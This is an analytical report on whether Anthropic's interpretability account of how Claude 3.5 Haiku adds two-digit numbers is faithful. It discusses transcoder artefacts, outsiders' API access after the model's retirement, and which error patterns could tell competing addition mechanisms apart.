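*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) ranks claims about features on a six-level scale, from a feature being present in a model's activity up to an explanation of how the model computes something. Claims near the top need support from an intervention and a measured change in behaviour. The 36+59 experiments provide both, so they support the claim that _6 + _9 affects the answer, but the claim that the model gets the answer by lookup needs more evidence.

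A transcoder can certainly produce a table that the original network lacks. The LessWrong write-up of *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives the details of the toy model mentioned earlier. The researchers set the weights of a small network by hand so that it computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer checks whether each pair differs, and the second layer checks whether both pairs do. The researchers then trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the output of both layers perfectly, but with enough pressure towards sparsity it used no second-layer features at all. Eight first-layer features did all the work. Four of them each recognised one of the four inputs for which the whole expression is true, and the other four detected pairs that did not differ. In the real network,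 cutting the link between the two layers breaks the computation. The transcoder had replaced that link with a table.

The sparsity penalty encourages this. It depends on the length of the vector formed by joining a feature's outputs to all layers. If one feature writes with strength 1 to each of four layers, that length is √4 = 2, while four features that each write with strength 1 to one layer have lengths that add up to 4. The penalty is therefore smaller when an early feature writes to several later layers than when new features activate there. When the same group trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2, its first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Transcoders trained to handle one layer each did not show this pattern.

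The toy example makes memorising easy, since the transcoder had 32 features per layer for only 16 inputs, whereas two-digit addition has 10,000 inputs. The graph for 36+59 also keeps lookup-table features and sum features as separate steps, so the transcoder hasn't collapsed the whole calculation into one step. It could still have merged several smaller steps into the _6 + _9 feature. Ameisen and colleagues found this kind of merging on a prompt about capital cities. Single-layer transcoders showed a chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another, and the chain disappeared in the cross-layer version.

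Anthropic's claim is about how the model adds, and two methods can give the same answer to every sum, so predicting the model's answers correctly isn't enough to show that the circuit is faithful. One commenter on the write-up argued that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, which is a reasonable standard for someone who wants to predict the model's answers.

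The lookup-table features could also come from the transcoder dividing up a continuous representation. If a model represents last digits as positions around a circle, as in Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix, a single feature for the whole circle would be active for every sum. The transcoder's training favours features that are rarely active, so it might cover the circle with many narrow features instead. Olah discusses the general case, in which many separate features accurately approximate one multidimensional feature. He treats it mainly as a failure to find the simplest description, which he considers less serious than describing the wrong mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues accept that their features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation. They add that some of the less important, roughly periodic features may be artefacts, but they don't say this about the lookup-table features.

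How specific the features are also depends on the size of the transcoder. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became more specific as the transcoder grew. The number of entries in the addition table and their narrowness may therefore partly reflect the decision to train 30 million features.

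The main argument on the other side is the parallelogram constraint, which supports some intermediate step but not necessarily a table. Whether the constraint applies to the model itself depends on how the model's neurons combine their inputs, and outsiders can judge that only from Anthropic's description. The constraint need not hold for gated MLPs, whose neurons multiply two quantities together. All the models studied in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* have gated MLPs.

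The cross-layer transcoder in the XOR example matched both layers exactly but still left out a step. For cross-layer transcoders, this weakens Olah's reassurance that having to match the model at every layer keeps a transcoder close to the model's method.

But his own example of an invented feature doesn't fit addition well. That feature memorised a single recurring input, so an equivalent feature for addition should respond to one particular sum, but the _6 + _9 feature responds to at least 100 sums, as well as to tables and citations.

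*Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested transcoders on a model built so that the researchers knew its true features. The outputs of the recovered features had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with those of the true features. Sparse autoencoders, which break down a layer's activity without modelling how the layer computes it, scored 0.465. This favours Anthropic's choice of tool, but 0.709 is well short of a perfect match. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* argues that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". If that were true of _6 + _9, the feature would correspond to a real component of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the case that it is an artefact would be much weaker.

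Olah has suggested that Jacobian matching might reduce the problem. This trains the transcoder to match both the model's outputs and how those outputs respond to small changes in the input. In his toy model, it removed the memorised feature. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, still describes it as a proposed solution. Anthropic did not use it for the transcoder behind the 36+59 circuit.

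## What access have outsiders had to Claude 3.5 Haiku, and what is left?

Outsiders could never look inside Claude 3.5 Haiku to check for a lookup table, but for a while they could test it on sums. *Anthropic’s Claude 3.5 Haiku model now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2024), an announcement from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, dates the model's release on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, to 4 November 2024. When Anthropic published its addition papers on 27 March 2025, anyone with an account could send the model prompts. Anthropic lists only one dated version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so these users were presumably using the model that the papers describe.

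According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company announced Claude 3.5 Haiku's retirement on 19 December 2025 and retired the model on 19 February 2026. Requests to the model now fail on platforms that Anthropic operates. Outsiders had just under eleven months between the publication of Anthropic's account and the model's retirement, and they knew about the retirement for only the last two.

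Bedrock and the service that Google manages on its own cloud set separate schedules:

| Host | Wind-down began | Scheduled end | Time since the addition papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-operated platforms | 19 December 2025 | 19 February 2026 | Just under 11 months |
| Amazon Bedrock | 19 December 2025 | 19 June 2026 | Just under 15 months |
| Google-managed service | 5 January 2026 | 5 July 2026 | Just over 15 months |

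The extra months helped only existing customers. AWS bars new customers once a model enters the wind-down, and it warned existing ones to expect higher prices in the last phase, which began on 19 March 2026 for this model (*Model lifecycle*). Existing customers could also lose access if they didn't use the model for 15 days, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*. Google Cloud also restricts the model to existing customers (*Partner model deprecations*).

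The Bedrock and Google end dates are scheduled dates, and neither AWS nor Google has publicly confirmed that the shutdowns happened on time. AWS's tables from autumn 2026 don't list Claude 3.5 Haiku among the models awaiting shutdown or those already shut down. Claude Opus 4, which was due to shut down on 31 May 2026, is also missing from both tables, so the omission doesn't show that Claude 3.5 Haiku is still available. AWS says that requests fail on or soon after the end date unless a customer has a private arrangement with the provider, so ordinary customers have most likely lost access everywhere.

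### What an API test of addition needs

Ameisen and colleagues traced how the model completes the plain text "calc: 36+59=", where the answer immediately follows the equals sign. Repeating this setup through an API requires exact control over the model's input. Anthropic's Messages API divides text into user and model turns. If the user's message ends in "36+59=", the markers between turns separate the equals sign from the answer. The model may then add the numbers at a different token, or begin its reply with "The answer is".

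The experimenter can avoid this by writing the start of the model's reply. Anthropic's 2025 documentation gives an example in which the caller begins the reply with "Hello, my name is" and the model continues with "Claude". The code examples use Claude Sonnet 4, not Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they present the technique as part of the interface. An outsider could have begun the reply with "calc: 36+59=" and let the model continue. The surrounding conversation would still differ from Anthropic's prompt, but the answer would come right after the equals sign in both.

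Starting the model's reply for it also stops it from writing out intermediate steps. If it first writes that 6 and 9 make 15, it can read the carried 1 from its own text. The final answer is then weak evidence of how it adds in a single forward pass.

Repeated sampling matters because a language model doesn't simply produce an answer. It gives every possible next token a score, turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. A setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favours the likely tokens. If z(i) is the score of token i, its probability is

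p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / [ exp(z(1)/T) + exp(z(2)/T) + … ]

At T = 1 the draws follow the model's probabilities, and close to 0 the model almost always gives its most likely choice. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility (beta)*, 2025 documentation for developers using Claude through OpenAI's software, lists a temperature range of 0 to 1 and a limit of one reply per request. So an outsider could get the model's most likely answer at 0, or send the same sum many times at 1 and count the answers.

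Outsiders apparently couldn't get the token probabilities themselves. OpenAI's software has a setting for requesting them, called logprobs, but Anthropic's compatibility layer for that software ignored it and returned an empty field. Anthropic's own interface may have differed, but when the same documentation recommends that interface for its fuller features, it lists PDF processing, citations, extended thinking and prompt caching, but not token probabilities.

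The lack of token probabilities was the most serious gap for testing the addition circuit. Claude 3.5 Haiku's top answer to a two-digit sum is reliably correct, so the useful evidence would be in how likely the wrong answers are, for example whether 85 gets more probability than 94 on 36+59. A single request could show this if it returned token probabilities. Sampling takes about 3/p draws to have a 95% chance of seeing an answer of probability p at least once, which is 3,000 draws for an answer that comes up once in a thousand.

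Anthropic treated any temperature setting above 1 as 1. A higher temperature would have made rare answers easier to find. Suppose, in an invented example, that 95 has a probability of 99.9% and 85 has the other 0.1%. At a temperature of 2, the chance of getting 85 would rise to about 3%, and 100 draws would probably include it.

Google Cloud lists a quota of 80 requests a minute for Claude 3.5 Haiku in one US region. At that rate, an outsider could have asked the model all 10,000 sums from 0+0 to 99+99 once in about two hours. Measuring rare errors would have required many more answers. At 3,000 answers per sum, an outsider could have covered about 38 sums a day, so the whole grid would have taken about 260 days, which is too long to be practical.

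Saved replies from the model are still usable as data, but outsiders can no longer rerun the prompts to check them or add a control that the original experimenter forgot.

### Why a newer model is a different test

Anthropic recommends Claude Haiku 4.5 as the replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which may be reasonable for someone who runs an app. But anyone who tested the addition claims on it would be studying a different model. The two models have different weights, and training could have led them to add differently even if both always answer 95. Anthropic's features, operand plots and interventions describe only the older model.

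Haiku 4.5's mistakes would not show how Claude 3.5 Haiku added numbers. If Haiku 4.5 made exactly the mistakes a schoolbook carrying method would produce, Anthropic's account of Claude 3.5 Haiku could still be right. If it instead made the mistakes the two-pathway account predicts, this would mildly support Anthropic's account, because it would suggest that models trained in similar ways tend to end up with similar methods. The similar feature families that Ameisen and colleagues found in their 18-layer model also suggest this.

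Haiku 4.5 at least allows most of the same tests. It accepts a temperature setting in older versions of the API, and a caller can still write the start of its reply. Anthropic promised to keep it until 15 October 2026, and although that date has passed, the company lists it as active.

Later models are harder to test in this way. According to Anthropic, API version 2026-10-21 removed temperature and two related settings, top_p and top_k, which restrict the draw to the more likely tokens, so requests that include any of them now return an error. Earlier API versions still accept these settings for older models, but reject non-default values on Claude 4.7 and later. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the current version of that documentation, adds that any temperature below 1 causes an error on these models and that the API still ignores logprobs. Outsiders can still send the same sum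 many times and count the answers, but they can't reduce the randomness to get the top answer directly.

Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* describe further obstacles on Claude Haiku 5.5, released on 7 October 2026:

- The API can reject a request that starts the model's reply.
- The model can reason before it answers, and does so by default. Unless the caller asks for a summary, the API leaves out the text of this reasoning, so a carry worked out in words could go unseen.
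- Its tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, produces more tokens for the same text than the one in Haiku 4.5.

The new tokenizer could change the task itself. Claude 3.5 Haiku produces 95 as one token, so it has to compute both digits at once. If a newer model wrote 95 as two tokens, it would write the 9 first and could use another forward pass to compute the 5. It would still have to account for the carry before writing the 9, but it wouldn't need to combine size and last digit into a single answer. The release notes don't cover whether the new tokenizer splits numbers differently.

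### What readers can still inspect

Readers can use the published data whether or not the model is available. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues show the Claude 3.5 Haiku circuit for 36+59 as a supernode diagram, and readers can hover over a box to see the features inside it. The full interactive graph they link for the same sum comes from the 18-layer model, so readers can compare the simplified account with a detailed graph only for that smaller model.

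A reader can still check the label of a Claude 3.5 Haiku feature, such as _6 + _9, against the feature's operand and output plots. The operand plot covers every sum in its range, so Anthropic can't have made the label look better by picking favourable examples within that range.

The feature visualisations also include snippets of text from four public datasets: Common Corpus, The Pile with its books removed, and two collections of chatbot conversations. Some snippets show where a feature is most active, and others show it at progressively lower levels of activity. The weaker examples are useful because a label can fit a feature's strongest responses but not the rest.

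A mismatch between the published account and the data Anthropic released would be a real problem for the account. If everything matches, the account is consistent with that data, but this is weaker than an independent replication because the same team trained the transcoder, computed the activations and drew the plots. Outsiders can't recompute the plots for Claude 3.5 Haiku to check them.

Even the detailed graphs leave things out, because the researchers prune them before publication. They measure what remains with a completeness score, roughly the share of the input to important nodes that the displayed graph accounts for. On one acronym prompt, the default setting kept 55 nodes and scored 0.70, while a setting that pruned less kept 236 nodes and scored 0.87. A reader who sees no carrying feature in a pruned graph therefore can't conclude that the full graph had none.

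Anthropic also released the code for its graph interface, along with guidance on training transcoders and pruning graphs. The interface only displays graphs that someone has already computed. Computing a new one requires the model's weights, so outsiders can't use the interface to trace Claude 3.5 Haiku on another sum or to try a new intervention.

### Could the model come back?

Anthropic still has the model. About six weeks before it announced Claude 3.5 Haiku's retirement, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It listed lost research on past models among the downsides of retiring them, and explained that the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to the number it serves. Anthropic says it hopes to make past models publicly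 available again "at some point", but gives no date.

Claude Opus 3 is the one precedent for keeping a retired model available. Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026 but kept it on its chat service for paying users and offered API access on request, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company chose Opus 3 partly because many users and researchers were attached to its character, and did not commit to doing the same for every model. A similar arrangement for Claude 3.5 Haiku would let outsiders resume testing its addition. They would need an older API version to set the temperature, since the newest version has removed the setting for every model.

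Anthropic's preservation commitment covers model weights and doesn't mention research tools such as the 30-million-feature transcoder. If Anthropic lost or discarded that transcoder, researchers with the weights could train another, but the new features might divide the computation differently, and _6 + _9 might not reappear as a single group.

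## What wrong answers would the two-pathway account predict?

Wrong answers could help show how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds, because two methods that both give 95 can fail in different ways. But Haiku's top answer was right on all 10,000 prompts that Ameisen and colleagues used, so there are no errors to study in the range where they documented the circuit. The 18-layer research model was 98.6% accurate, which means about 140 wrong answers, but the researchers don't list them, and outsiders can't query that model.

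### Finding errors to study

An experimenter could try harder sums. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) offer a simple model of why long numbers expose rare failures. If a model gets each borderline carry wrong with probability p, independently of the others, it gets a sum with n of them right with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, the model is right 99% of the time on a sum with one borderline carry, but only 86% of the time on a sum with 15 borderline carries.

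Using harder sums assumes that the model adds long numbers the way it adds short ones. Anthropic's operand plots stop at 99, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found a sharp break at 100 in how GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, represents numbers. Claude 3.5 Haiku can write answers up to 999 as a single token. It has to split larger answers across several tokens, and new kinds of error appear. For example, a model may misalign the numbers and treat 555,555 + 123,456 as 5,555,550 + 123,456, which reveals little about how it adds digits. Adding more than two numbers at once also causes errors, but a lookup-table feature such as _6 + _9 takes only two digits, so a third number would need an extra step that Anthropic hasn't described.

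Another option is to stay with two-digit sums and look at the less likely answers. If 85 is the second most likely answer to 36+59, the model may give that answer when part of the circuit fails. This assumes that the addition circuit produces the second most likely answer, which could instead come from a general bias toward certain numbers, such as the bias toward smaller answers that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in GPT-J.

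Estimating the probabilities by repeated sampling can produce wrong answers even when nothing in the circuit has failed, because the random draw can pick an answer with a lower score.

### When one pathway fails

Anthropic hasn't published predictions about errors. The predictions below follow from the nearest-number rule, the idealisation in which the model picks the number with the right last digit that is closest to its size estimate.

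Suppose the last digit is right but the size estimate is poor. If the estimate for 36+59 is 88, the rule gives 85, because 85 is closer to 88 than 95 is. If the estimate is 101, the rule gives 105. Whenever the estimate is off by more than 5 and less than 15, the answer is off by exactly 10 and still ends in the right digit.

If the estimate is exactly right but the last digit is wrong, the answer is never more than 5 away from the true sum. For example, the answer is 94 if the last-digit pathway produces a 4, and 98 if it produces an 8.

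Experiments on a different model give some support to this pairing of failures and errors. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2-XL further on sums of numbers up to 260 until it reached 99.74% accuracy. When they removed the components that represent rough size from its MLP layers, accuracy fell to 35.89%, and the wrong answers were off by 10, 50 or 100, with the last digit correct. When they instead removed the components for last digits and other remainders from the attention layers, accuracy fell to 78.36%, and the errors were all smaller than 6. A copy they trained from scratch never developed the remainder components, and its wrong answers were all within 2 of the true sum.

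However, schoolbook addition produces the same kinds of error. Someone who adds 36 and 59 on paper and forgets to carry the 1 also gets 85. Someone who carries a 1 unnecessarily when adding 32 and 51 gets 93, which is 10 too many. A slip in the ones column of 36+59, such as taking 6+9 to be 14, gives 94, which is off by 1.

Errors of exactly 10 are therefore consistent with both accounts, however often they occur. Zhou and colleagues found that the errors of several closed models were mostly multiples of 10, and hypothesised that these models use the same components as GPT-2-XL. The data fit their hypothesis, but they would also fit a model that sometimes drops a carry.

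### If the estimate ignored the ones digits

The accounts can still predict errors on different sums. A crude version of the size pathway might use only the tens digits. The ones digits of two random numbers add up to 9 on average, so a sensible estimate would be the sum of the tens plus 9. For 36+59 this is 30 + 50 + 9 = 89. The nearest numbers ending in 5 are 85, which is 4 away, and 95, which is 6 away, so this method gives 85 instead of the correct 95.

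In general, if the ones digits add up to u, the estimate is off by 9 − u. There are 100 possible pairs of ones digits:

| Ones digits add up to | Digit pairs | Estimate | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 10 | 6 to 9 too high | 10 too many |
| 4 | 5 | 5 too high | Tie between the right answer and 10 too many |
| 5 to 13 | 70 | At most 4 off | Right |
| 14 | 5 | 5 too low | Tie between the right answer and 10 too few |
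| 15 to 18 | 10 | 6 to 9 too low | 10 too few |

The model would fail on 20 of the 100 possible pairs of ones digits, all with very low or very high sums. It would answer correctly when the ones digits add up to 9 or 10.

If a model carries and its difficulty lies in judging whether a column reaches 10, it would be most likely to fail in those same safe cases. Bie and colleagues call these failures close carry errors, in which the model carries when a column adds up to 9 or doesn't carry when it adds up to 10. Examples are answering 99 to 34+55 and answering 80 to 34+56. Answering 85 to 36+59 also drops a carry, but it isn't a close carry error because 6+9 is 15. In the ones column, 19 of the 100 digit pairs add up to 9 or 10.

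The direction of the errors doesn't show whether they come from the crude estimate or from mistakes in carrying. Both give answers that are 10 too low only when there is a carry, and 10 too high only when there isn't.

Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a test of this kind on GPT-J. They reasoned that if the model was dropping carries, its answers should be 10 too low mainly when the ones digits add up to 10 or more. They used a chi-squared test, which checks whether two things occur together more often than chance would suggest, and rejected the explanation after finding no significant link. A positive result would have been harder to interpret, because the crude estimate would also produce these errors on sums with a carry. The test would then have needed to separate ones-digit totals of 15 to 18 from totals near 10.

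Bie and colleagues classify a wrong answer by its first wrong digit, reading from left to right. For 10+19, any answer from 30 to 39 therefore counts as a close carry error. But 39 is 10 too high and has the right last digit, while 31 is only 2 too high and has the wrong last digit. On the two-pathway account, these errors come from failures of different pathways, so a test of that account has to score them separately.

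### How a finer estimate hides the pattern

If Claude 3.5 Haiku used the crude estimate with this rule, it would get about 2,000 of the 10,000 prompts wrong, not counting ties. Its perfect score therefore rules out some versions of the two-pathway account, including this one. The published features also suggest a finer estimate, since "near 36 plus near 60" depends partly on the ones digits.

It takes surprisingly little extra precision to remove the pattern. Suppose the estimate picks up a fraction k of the difference between the ones total and its average:

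estimate = sum of the tens + 9 + k(u − 9)

This is the crude estimate when k = 0 and exact when k = 1. Its error is (1 − k)(9 − u), which is at most 9(1 − k). At k = 0.5 the error is at most 4.5, so the rule always gives the correct sum.

A real estimate would also have errors unrelated to the ones digits. Suppose these follow a normal distribution around the true sum with standard deviation σ. Only errors of more than 5 change the answer:

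| σ | Share of sums with a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.09% |
| 2 | 1.2% |
| 2.5 | 4.6% |
| 3 | 9.6% |

On these assumptions, the 18-layer model's 1.4% error rate corresponds to a σ of about 2, if all its errors come from the size pathway. For Claude 3.5 Haiku to make less than one mistake in 10,000 sums, σ would have to be below about 1.3.

When the estimate is otherwise exact, these errors are spread evenly across all sums of the ones digits. They also go in both directions, which carrying doesn't explain well. The model might answer 105 to 36+59, which would mean carrying 2, or 73 to 32+51, where there is no carry to forget. Schoolbook addition could produce these answers only through another mistake, such as adding 3 and 5 to get 7. Errors in the wrong direction for a carry mistake are therefore better evidence for a noisy size estimate than errors of 10 in general.

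If the model rounded each number to the nearest ten before adding, it would produce a different pattern of errors. Its estimate for 34+54 would be 80, and the rule would choose 78 over the correct 88. For 36+56 the estimate would be 100, and the rule would choose 102 over the correct 92. A carry mistake would instead make the first answer too high and the second too low. This version fails on 21 of the 100 digit pairs, nearly all outside the groups where errors from the crude estimate or close carry errors would appear.

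The two-pathway claim doesn't by itself predict which sums a model will get wrong. The errors also depend on how the size pathway makes its estimate, and Anthropic's account doesn't specify that precisely enough to predict them.

### Errors from repeating waves

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that models represent a number partly as positions on several circles, where the positions repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. This is a Fourier mechanism, meaning it builds the answer from repeating waves. For example, the wave that repeats every 2 numbers separates odd from even, and the one that repeats every 100 indicates rough size. Ameisen and colleagues say their own features look like high- and low-precision versions of this method, so the two accounts overlap.

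A simplified version shows what errors to expect. Let s be the true sum, give all four waves equal weight, and score each possible answer n by

cos(2π(n−s)/2) + cos(2π(n−s)/5) + cos(2π(n−s)/10) + cos(2π(n−s)/100)

Each wave contributes 1 when the candidate fits it perfectly and −1 when it is exactly out of step. The table shows the scores for candidates at various distances from the true sum, first with everything working and then with the odd-even wave reversed:

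| Distance from the true sum | All waves working | Odd-even wave reversed | Odd-even wave reversed and no wave of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **4.00** | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.12 | **3.12** | 2.31 |
| 2 | 1.49 | −0.51 | −0.82 |
| 5 | −0.05 | 1.95 | **2.95** |
| 10 | 3.81 | 1.81 | 0.81 |

When every wave works, the highest-scoring wrong answers in the table are those 10 away from the true sum, which score 3.81 against the true sum's 4. A small disturbance could push one of them ahead, so a Fourier mechanism also predicts errors of exactly 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark explain GPT-J's errors similarly. The scores GPT-J gives to possible answers most often repeat every 10 numbers, which strongly promotes the answers 10 above and 10 below the true sum.

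A distinctive prediction is an error of exactly 5. If a model works out the last digit from whether the sum is odd or even and from its remainder after division by 5, a mistake about odd and even alone turns 95 into 90 or 100. This prediction holds only if the wave of 10 is missing or weak. Otherwise, the wave makes answers 5 away less likely, and the most likely mistake is an error of 1. Kantamneni and Tegmark's account includes a wave of 10, so a lack of errors of 5 would not be evidence against their account.

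The four waves also give 95 and 195 exactly the same score. Kantamneni and Tegmark's full representation includes a component that grows linearly with the number, which could distinguish the two. If that component failed, the model could be off by exactly 100.

### Errors from a separate circuit for each digit

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) suggests that models represent a number as separate digits. If a model also had a separate circuit for each digit of the answer, a failure in one circuit would normally change only that digit. The result might be far from the right answer in value, even though the other digits were correct.

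A failure in the tens circuit could turn 95 into 85, but also into 65 or 25. The nearest-number rule would give 65 only if the size estimate were off by at least 25, and a reasonably precise size pathway should rarely miss by that much. If a large share of wrong answers were off by 20, 30 or 40, that would therefore favour separate digit circuits.

A failure in the ones circuit is easiest to recognise when the true sum is next to a multiple of 10. If the model adds 34+55, which is 89, but gets 1 as the last digit, separate circuits would keep the tens digit at 8 and give 81, while the nearest-number rule would give 91, which is closer to 89. When Anthropic suppressed features, the model answered 98 and 91 instead of 95. These errors fit both accounts because 95 is midway between 90 and 100.

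Separate circuits would still need to handle carries. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) propose that models use only the next column to the right when deciding whether to carry. For 147+255 = 402, a model that writes one digit at a time has to choose the first digit before it has worked out the rest. The middle digits add up to 9, which produces a carry only if one arrives from the ones column. On their account, the model can't use the ones column at this point, so it guesses, and half the time it starts with a 3.

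They calculate that a model using this shortcut would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time when adding two numbers. They count all 19 possible column totals, from 0 to 18, as equally common. But 9 is the most common total, produced by 10 of the 100 digit pairs, so the accuracy would be 95% for random digits.

One-column lookahead predicts no errors on two-digit sums for Claude 3.5 Haiku, because the model writes the whole answer as one token and Baeumel and colleagues apply the limit only to columns beyond the token that the model is writing. Claude 3.5 Haiku's perfect score on these sums is therefore as compatible with this shortcut as with Anthropic's account. The shortcut can fail on two-digit sums in a model that writes one digit at a time. For 47 + 55 = 102, the tens digits add up to 9, so such a model would have to guess whether the answer reaches 100. Testing lookahead in a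 model that writes three digits per token requires longer numbers, such as 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, where the carry starts in the tens column, passes through the hundreds and changes the last digit of the first token.

### Comparing the predictions

The table uses 36+59 = 95 as its example except where it gives another sum. "Two pathways" means the nearest-number rule.

| Error | Two pathways | Schoolbook carrying | Fourier waves | One circuit per digit |
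|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 too few (85) | Estimate too low | Forgotten carry | Closest rival | Tens digit wrong by 1 |
| 10 too many despite a carry (105) | Estimate too high | Needs another mistake | Closest rival | Needs two wrong digits |
| 30 too few (65) | Needs a very bad estimate | Tens added wrongly | Less likely than 85 | Tens digit wrong by 3 |
| 5 too few (90) | Wrong last digit | Ones added wrongly | Odd-even failure with no wave of 10 | Wrong ones digit |
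| 91 for a true sum of 89 | Wrong last digit | Ones added wrongly, then carried | Possible | Needs two wrong digits |
| Errors of 10 mainly at ones totals of 0–3 and 15–18 | Only if the estimate neglects the ones digits | Not expected | Not expected | Not expected |
| Errors of 10 mainly at ones totals of 9 and 10 | Not expected | Expected if borderline carries are hard | Not expected | Expected if borderline carries are hard |

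### A test that could separate them

A fair test should be pre-registered, meaning that researchers publish their predictions, scoring rules and sample size before collecting data. Otherwise they could choose a version of the size estimate that fits whatever errors turn up.

The model would need to make some mistakes and to write numbers up to 999 as single tokens. Bie and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1's token count rises by one for every three digits, which suggests that it groups digits this way. The experimenter could use 30,000 different sums of two three-digit numbers, with totals below 1,000, divided equally into three groups by what the ones digits add up to:

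- **Extreme:** 0 to 3, or 15 to 18.
- **Borderline:** 9 or 10.
- **Other:** any other total.

Half the sums in each group should involve a carry from the ones column. Any general tendency toward smaller answers would then affect sums with and without a carry equally. The tens digits should add up to a number from 1 to 7, so that an answer that is 10 too high or too low still has the correct hundreds digit.

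The experimenter would ask for each sum once, with the answer straight after the equals sign, and score the first number in the reply. Bie and colleagues count a reply as correct if any number in it is right, which suits a study of general accuracy but would hide some of the errors the experimenter is looking for.

The main measure is how errors of exactly 10 divide between the extreme and borderline groups, which should be about evenly if the ones digits make no difference. With 100 such errors, a split at least as uneven as 61 to 39 would arise by chance less than 4% of the time. The model would produce 100 if it made this mistake on 0.5% of the 20,000 sums in these two groups. Even 40 errors would give about a 90% chance of detecting a real three-to-one split, but with fewer than 40 the researchers should call the result inconclusive.

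If most errors fall in the extreme group, that would suggest a size estimate that neglects the ones digits. A majority in the borderline group would suggest trouble with carrying. An even split could come from randomly forgotten carries, a noisy size estimate or a Fourier mechanism. Forgotten carries would put all the errors in the direction a carry mistake can explain. The other two would each put about half in the opposite direction, so this test could not tell them apart. Rounding each number to the nearest ten would put most of the errors in the third group, in the wrong direction for a carry mistake.

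The borderline sums can also test for separate digit circuits, because they all end in 9 or 0. For 245+114 = 359, the experimenter would compare how often the model gives answers close in value, such as 361, with how often it gives answers that differ only in the last digit, such as 351.

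## What errors do language models make when they add?

Researchers have catalogued addition errors in many models, mostly on sums much harder than the ones Anthropic traced. Bie and colleagues, all at Google, tested Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the last both with and without the ability to run code. They tested each model on 10,000 random sums of two numbers of equal length, with 100 sums for every length from 1 to 100 digits. The prompt was "What is A + B? Write just the answer."

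Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer, and most models already made a noticeable share of mistakes at 20 digits. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro with code, which usually calculated the answer with a short Python script. It still made mistakes when it didn't use a script or miscopied the result.

Most of the wrong answers fit one of two patterns, misalignment or a close carry error. The researchers count an error as misalignment if at least the first six digits of the answer match the sum produced by shifting one of the numbers sideways. A random answer would match about 0.002% of the time. Close carry errors involve a column whose total, including any carry into it, is 9 or 10.

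| Model | Wrong answers that fit either pattern | Digits per token | Most common misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | Up to 3 | 3 places |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | Up to 3 | 3 places |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | Up to 3 | Not stated |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 | 1 place |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 | 1 place |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 | 1 place |

The models made very different kinds of errors, which the combined percentages don't show. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes were close carry errors, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were misalignments. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 92.4% therefore mainly reflects errors in lining up digits and provides little evidence about how the model carries.

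### Could the models write out their working?

If the models wrote out long addition before answering, their errors would be weak evidence about a circuit that works in one forward pass, like the one reported for 36+59.

The instruction to write just the answer discourages visible working, but some models can also reason before they reply. According to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*, users have to switch on this "extended thinking" in every Anthropic model since Claude Sonnet 3.7, including Opus 4.1. Bie and colleagues don't mention switching it on, so Opus 4.1 probably answered without it. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro can also reason before answering, and the paper doesn't give their settings. Some of those two models' errors may come from mistakes in written working or in copying its result.

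Opus 4.1 is therefore the better guide to unaided addition, but it doesn't produce long answers in a single pass. A 75-digit answer takes about 25 tokens, and the model can use the digits it has already written when it produces each new token.

### What the carry errors show

Carry errors were much more common in columns totalling 9 or 10 than in other columns. At first sight, this suggests that the models carry as in schoolbook addition, but make mistakes when a column's total is near the threshold for carrying.

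A rough size estimate would produce the same pattern. Suppose a model writes three digits per token and has to add 111,382 and 111,613. It writes the first three digits of the answer before the last three, but the first three depend on whether 382 + 613 reaches 1,000. The total is 995, so a slightly high estimate would make the model write 223 instead of 222. The hundreds column comes to 9 when the total is just below 1,000 and to at least 10 when it is just above. An estimate that is unreliable only near 1,000 would therefore lead mostly to close carry errors.

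If Opus 4.1 adds each group of three digits as reliably as Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers, its carry errors should cluster where one token ends and the next begins. Errors in the middle of a token would mean that the addition within a single pass had failed. Bie and colleagues don't break the errors down by position within a token.

They do test their assumption that carry errors are independent of each other. They took sums with exactly 15 borderline carries and kept those that the model got right or failed through a close carry error. They then set p, the failure rate per borderline carry, to match the overall error rate. If the assumption holds, the chance of getting exactly i of these carries right before the first error is

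p(1 − p)ⁱ

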